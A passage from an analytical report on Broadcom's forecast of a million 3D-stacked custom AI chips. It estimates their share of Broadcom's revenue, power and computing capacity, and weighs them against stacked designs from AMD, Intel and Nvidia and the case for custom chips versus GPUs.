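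The table sets out the candidates. A dash means that the statements described above do not give the process.

| Customer | Chip | Process | Evidence of stacking | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Monaka | 2nm on 5nm | Confirmed | Samples in February 2026, volume in 2027 |
| Google and Anthropic | TPU 8i | – | None, and its volume makes stacking unlikely | In production shipment since mid-2026 |
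| Google | Next TPU | – | None; reported EMIB-T package could carry flat or stacked dies | Not announced |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | – | None; short development time suggests a flat chip | Shipping since mid-2026, 1.3 GW in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño's successor | – | None, but samples could arrive in 2027 | Deployment in 2028 |
| Meta | MTIA 400 and 450 | – | Chiplets, but no mention of stacking | Probably late 2026 and 2027 |
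| Meta | First 2nm MTIA, possibly MTIA 500 | 2nm | "Advanced packaging" only | Probably from the second half of 2027 |
| Two unnamed customers | Not named | – | None, but the schedule matches | From late 2026 |

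## What a million chips would mean beside Nvidia and AMD

A million stacked chips would be a modest part of Broadcom's AI business and a smaller part of the world's. The share depends on whether one measures money, electricity or computing power. All three measures need assumptions, because Broadcom does not appear to have published prices for its stacked chips, and only Monaka's power rating is public. The estimates below count each package as one chip, and would be much lower if Bharadwaj was counting bonded pairs or single dies.

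### Revenue

In February, Reuters described the forecast as potentially worth billions of dollars. At assumed prices of $5,000 to $20,000 a chip, a million chips would bring in $5 billion to $20 billion. On its September 2026 earnings call, Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $58 billion for fiscal 2026, about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028. Revenue from the million chips would therefore equal about 4% to 17% of the fiscal 2027 forecast.

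Estimates for Google's TPUs, Broadcom's best-selling custom chips, help narrow the price range. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) puts a TPU at $10,500 to $15,000 and an Nvidia Blackwell chip at $40,000 to $50,000. MEXC is a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes market news, so it is a weak source, but other evidence suggests similar TPU prices.

Broadcom's AI revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended in early August, and XPUs made up 73% of it, or $12.2 billion. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, published by Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Dividing XPU revenue by that estimate gives at most about $15,000 per TPU, or about $18,000 if the estimate covers the calendar quarter, when Broadcom's sales were higher. These are upper limits because XPU revenue includes other customers' chips.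 Epoch AI estimates TPU shipments by dividing spending by a modelled price, so these figures largely reproduce that price and are not fully independent evidence.

The cost of memory makes $5,000 too low a price for most accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts HBM at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the 288 gigabytes in Meta's MTIA 400 would cost $2,900 to $5,800 before Broadcom paid for any processor silicon. Broadcom's prices seem to include at least some of this memory, since its finance chief, Amie Thuener, said in September that the growing memory content of XPUs was reducing the company's gross margin. A server processor without HBM, such as Monaka, could well sell for less than $5,000.

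| Price per chip | Basis | Revenue from a million | Share of fiscal 2027 AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Assumed | $5 billion | 4% |
| $10,500 | Low TPU estimate | $10.5 billion | 9% |
| $15,000 | High TPU estimate | $15 billion | 13% |
| $20,000 | Assumed | $20 billion | 17% |

If the million includes 100,000 Monakas at about $3,000 and 900,000 accelerators at $10,500 to $20,000, sales would total roughly $10 billion to $18 billion. Broadcom expects $21.7 billion of AI revenue for the quarter ending 1 November 2026. Sales in November and December 2027, probably the busiest months for new products, would count towards fiscal 2028, so the chips' share of fiscal 2027 revenue would be lower than these totals suggest.

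The total could also be higher, because Tan expects each generation of XPU to cost much more than the last. The price also depends on whether Broadcom sells complete racks or only chips. According to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025), Anthropic ordered $21 billion of complete Ironwood racks, and Google planned capacity of more than a million TPUs. If the order covered a million TPUs, each would cost about $21,000, including its share of the rack. Tan told analysts in June 2026 that Broadcom was selling "only chips" and no racks, so that price is probably too high for a stacked chip sold on its own.

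### Electricity

A million chips that each use 1 kilowatt (kW) draw 1 gigawatt (GW) together. On its June call, Broadcom said it planned to ship about 10 GW of capacity in 2027, with more of it in the second half. The chips' draw is about 10% of that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 10 GW is the capacity of whole data centres and the 1 GW is the power of the chips alone.

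Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips. On that basis:

- Power of a million 1 kW chips: 1 GW
- Data-centre power needed to run them: about 2 GW
- Share of Broadcom's 10 GW: about 20%

If each chip used 1.4 kW, as Meta's MTIA 450 does, the chips would need 2.8 GW, or 28% of the total. Server processors such as Monaka, which uses at most 500 watts, would lower that share.

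The million chips' share would be 20% by electricity but 13% by revenue at $15,000 a chip, mostly because Broadcom's AI revenue includes the switches and other networking parts that connect accelerators. Tan expects these parts to settle at around 30% of the total. Without them, fiscal 2027 AI revenue would be about $80 billion, and the chips' $15 billion would be 19% of that.

The 10 GW figure is now less certain than it was in June. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein added up the customer figures on the September call and got roughly 10 GW for 2027 and 20 GW for 2028. Tan agreed with his totals but would not promise to ship all 30 GW in those two years, because some data centres might not be ready. Millward quotes him as being confident of shipping $350 billion of AI semiconductors over the same period instead.

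Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt determines how much capacity that money represents. Rasgon calculated $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, with the money spread over 30 GW. But Tan put the rate at $20 billion to $30 billion. At that rate, $115 billion would pay for only 4 to 6 GW in fiscal 2027, and the million chips would need between a third and a half of that capacity.

Rasgon's rate fits current TPU prices better. At $15,000 each, the 500,000 chips that 1 GW can run would cost $7.5 billion. If networking makes up 30% of the total, Broadcom's revenue would be $10.7 billion. Tan's rate would require chips that cost about two to three times as much per kilowatt. Even within the June call, Tan told one analyst that revenue per gigawatt was "relatively stable" and another that it "will increase". About 20% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the million chips' share, measured by electricity,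 but the true share could be twice as high.

### Computing power

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia accelerator that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, and it performs about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. Google's Ironwood performs about 2.3 times as many, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s. MTIA 400 counts as about 3 and MTIA 500 as about 5. The faster version of Monaka counts as about a twentieth of an H100, so even 150,000 Monakas would add the equivalent of fewer than 8,000 H100s.

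Accelerators would therefore provide almost all of the million chips' computing power. If 900,000 of the chips are accelerators, each as powerful as 2.3 to 5 H100s, their total is 2.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were about 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter. By number of chips, a million is about four months of TPU shipments at that rate. By the forecast's deadline, Broadcom could have taken most of two years to sell as many stacked chips as it sold TPUs between spring and autumn 2026.

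Forecasts of annual TPU volume give a similar proportion. MEXC cites a UBS forecast of 3.7 million for 2026. Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025*, which summarizes interviews with industry experts, gives 2 million to 3 million for 2026 and 3 million to 4 million for 2027. The lower 2026 range looks more accurate for Broadcom's TPUs. Its third-quarter shipments were about 65% higher than the second quarter's, which implies about 485,000 in the second. If the first quarter was no higher, Broadcom shipped at most about 1.8 million in nine months and would need to ship another 1.9 million in the fourth quarter to match UBS. (UBS may also have counted the TPUs that MediaTek helps make.)

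Nvidia's disclosed totals are older but much larger. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. The Blackwell figure counts dies, and each package has two, so Epoch AI halves it to 3 million packages. This is relevant to Broadcom's forecast because it shows that a chip company's public total can count dies rather than the packages customers buy.

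A million chips would thus equal about a third of the Blackwell packages that Nvidia shipped in their first year or so. Nvidia will be selling many more by 2027, but its unit sales for that year are unknown. A rough forecast for the whole market is possible, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all AI chips sold by early 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If annual sales always grew at that rate, the most recent year would account for 60% of the total:

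- Sold in 2025: 15 million × 0.6 = 9 million H100-equivalents
- Sold in 2026: 9 million × 2.5 = 22.5 million
- Sold in 2027: 22.5 million × 2.5 = about 56 million

If Broadcom sold all its stacked accelerators in 2027, they would be 4 to 8% of that year's total. If total sales only doubled each year after 2025, the 2027 total would be 36 million and the stacked chips' share 6 to 13%. Epoch AI's data leave out OpenAI's and Meta's own chips, so the real market is somewhat larger and the stacked chips' share smaller.

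Counting operations also misses the main purpose of stacking. A lower die full of SRAM adds no arithmetic, so it doesn't raise a chip's rating in H100-equivalents, even if the extra memory lets the chip answer users faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Stacked chips could therefore matter more for running models than their share of operations suggests, but Broadcom has published no performance results that would show how much more.

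### What Broadcom was first to do

AMD stacked the compute dies of an AI accelerator before Broadcom did. Its Instinct MI300X, launched in December 2023, uses hybrid bonding to attach eight compute dies to four I/O dies, with eight HBM stacks beside them. AMD was calling this arrangement 3.5D packaging a year before Broadcom launched its platform.

Broadcom made the first of its two "industry's first" claims in December 2024, for face-to-face 3.5D technology in XPUs. AMD's MI300X does not contradict it, because AMD's compute dies are bonded face to back. Intel's Data Center GPU Max, launched in 2023, comes closer to contradicting it. It had compute dies stacked face to face on base dies, with HBM in the same package, but Intel joined the dies with solder. Broadcom's claim holds only for the combination of face-to-face stacking, hybrid copper bonding and 3.5D packaging in a custom chip. That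 combination is still a technical advance, because hybrid bonds allow many more connections than solder.

The second claim, from February 2026, is that Monaka is the first 2nm custom compute SoC on the platform. Because the claim covers only custom chips, it excludes AMD's accelerators, which AMD sells to many buyers. AMD had shown one that also has stacked 2nm compute dies, the MI455X, the month before, though Broadcom may have shipped samples of a 2nm stacked chip to its customer before AMD did.

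Press coverage has made the February claim sound more important for AI than it is. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes the chip that Broadcom began shipping as having four 2nm compute dies, one I/O die and six HBM stacks, but those specifications belong to the lead accelerator from Broadcom's 2024 launch. The chip that began shipping was Monaka, a server processor without HBM. AMD has been selling stacked AI accelerators for three years.

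### Stacked chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia

AMD has also sold stacked accelerators in volume. Its revenue from AI accelerators exceeded $5 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from the MI300 family. At an assumed $15,000 each, that is more than 300,000 packages in one year. Broadcom's one million chips would be about three times as many, spread over almost two years. The forecast is therefore ambitious for a new platform but not for the industry.

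AMD's later designs use the same basic structure. The MI355X, on sale since 2025, stacks eight compute dies on two larger I/O dies. The MI455X combines 2nm and 3nm dies with 432 gigabytes of HBM4, and AMD planned to start shipping it in the second half of 2026. It is the closest competitor to the large 3.5D accelerators Broadcom has described, and AMD has had three generations to learn how to design and test such chips.

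Intel has discontinued the Data Center GPU Max. Its main stacked product in late 2026 is Clearwater Forest, a server processor with up to 288 cores. The package has 12 compute dies on three base dies, joined by hybrid bonds at the same 9 µm pitch as Monaka's. Clearwater Forest competes more directly with Monaka than with Broadcom's accelerators.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, has not needed stacked compute dies so far; Blackwell and Rubin both have two large compute dies side by side. In March 2026 Nvidia added die stacking to its public roadmap for Feynman, the generation planned for 2028. If Broadcom keeps to its schedule, its customers will have stacked accelerators a year or more before Nvidia's customers do.

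| Company | Product | Type | Stacked dies | Joint | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Data Center GPU Max | Accelerator | Compute on base dies | Solder, face to face | Launched in 2023, since discontinued |
| AMD | MI300X | Accelerator | 8 compute on 4 I/O | Hybrid bond, face to back | Launched in December 2023 |
| AMD | MI355X | Accelerator | 8 compute on 2 I/O | Hybrid bond | On sale since 2025 |
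| AMD | MI455X | Accelerator | 2nm compute dies on older silicon | Hybrid bond | Planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Intel | Clearwater Forest | Server processor | 12 compute on 3 base | Hybrid bond | Launched in 2026 |
| Fujitsu and Broadcom | Monaka | Server processor | 4 core on 4 cache | Hybrid bond, face to face | Samples in 2026, volume in 2027 |
| Nvidia | Feynman | Accelerator | Not given | Not given | Planned for 2028 |

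AMD's and Nvidia's sales are good evidence that stacking does not decide who sells the most chips. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $102.3 billion in its fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. That was about 20 times AMD's accelerator revenue for nearly the same period, even though only AMD's chips had stacked compute dies.

### The case for custom chips

Price is the strongest argument for a custom chip. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems costs $38,000 to $49,000. The GPU has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so each H100-equivalent costs $15,000 to $20,000. An Ironwood costs $10,500 to $15,000, or $4,600 to $6,500 per H100-equivalent, which is about a third of the Blackwell figure.

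The real saving is smaller because the TPU price is only what Google pays Broadcom. Google also pays its own engineers to design the chip and write software for it, and servers, buildings and electricity add costs to both options. Tan claims that OpenAI's Jalapeño can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. That figure comes from a supplier, but it is a more plausible saving for a complete system.

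Much of the price difference comes from profit margins. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, an earlier Blackwell GPU, costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make and sells for several times that. The cost of stacking is minor by comparison. Even if bonding added 10% to the cost of making a chip like the B200, that would be $640, while a GB300 GPU sells for over $20,000 more than a TPU.

A custom chip can also leave out circuits its owner does not need and balance memory, arithmetic and networking to suit its owner's models. Tan says that Jalapeño does more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and is comparable to the newer Vera Rubin on OpenAI's workloads. He makes a similar claim for TPU 8i. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for its own workloads, so a buyer with different models might get different results. Vera Rubin had barely reached customers at the time. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not recorded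 any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

Jalapeño and TPU 8i, Broadcom's best examples of chips that can compete with Nvidia's, are probably not 3D stacked, so their performance comes from other things, such as a close fit between the chip and the model. Stacking may improve the next generation, but Broadcom's customers did not need it to get a useful alternative to a GPU.

Large buyers can benefit from custom chips before using them, because a customer that can credibly switch to TPUs has a stronger position in negotiations with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* argues that TPUs offer so much performance for their total cost that a customer gains from adopting them "even before turning one on". Nvidia can respond by cutting prices, and its margins are high enough to allow large cuts.

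### The case for Nvidia

A company that orders a custom chip has to spread the development cost over its own purchases. If designing the chip and its software costs $500 million, that adds $500 to each chip in an order of a million, but $25,000 to each in an order of 20,000, which eliminates the saving. Nvidia can spread the same kind of cost over millions of GPUs and thousands of customers, so most companies will never have a reason to order their own chip.

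Software is another advantage for Nvidia. Third Bridge's expert called software Google's biggest challenge with TPUs, because most AI developers use the PyTorch programming framework and CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. A laboratory with hundreds of engineers can rewrite its most important programs for a new chip, but a smaller company usually wants its existing code to run unchanged. Nvidia also sells the links and switches that join its GPUs, so a customer can buy a complete system whose parts work together.

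General-purpose chips are safer than custom ones when models change. A customer has to settle what its custom accelerator will do long before the chip goes into service, and then expects to use it for years. If AI developers move to a method that needs a different balance of memory and arithmetic, a GPU is more likely to remain useful. An owner can also find other users for an unwanted GPU more easily than for a chip designed around OpenAI's models.

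Resale value matters to lenders as well as owners, and Nvidia's wider market makes it easier to judge what used GPUs will be worth. Broadcom has set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help OpenAI and Anthropic pay for more than 20 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion is for a 1 GW deployment by Anthropic. Thuener said that Broadcom might guarantee part of the equipment's resale value where necessary, although she considers the risk low.

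Which case is stronger depends largely on who buys most of the world's computing power. Tan thinks demand comes from a few developers of leading models, and that businesses mostly use those models over the internet instead of buying accelerators themselves. If that continues, six customers are enough for Broadcom to build a very large business. If demand spreads to thousands of companies and governments that run their own models, Nvidia and AMD are better placed to supply them. Wheatley (2026) wrote in September, in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, that Nvidia's GPUs still handled most AI work.

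Broadcom also sells networking equipment for systems that use other companies' chips, so its AI business does not depend entirely on the success of custom chips (XPUs). Charlie Kawwas, who runs its semiconductor business, said in September that large data-centre companies were using its Tomahawk 6 switch even where they did not use its XPUs. Networking made up almost 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter to early May, partly because of sales for systems without XPUs.

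Broadcom also faces competition in the custom chip market. Google already uses MediaTek for one version of its current TPU, and TrendForce cites supply-chain sources who expect MediaTek to keep its role in the TPU v9t, due in the fourth quarter of 2027. Tan accepted in June that Google would want more than one supplier. Experience with stacked dies could help Broadcom keep the most difficult designs, but TSMC sells the underlying bonding process to other companies, so Broadcom's lead depends on how quickly those companies learn to use it.
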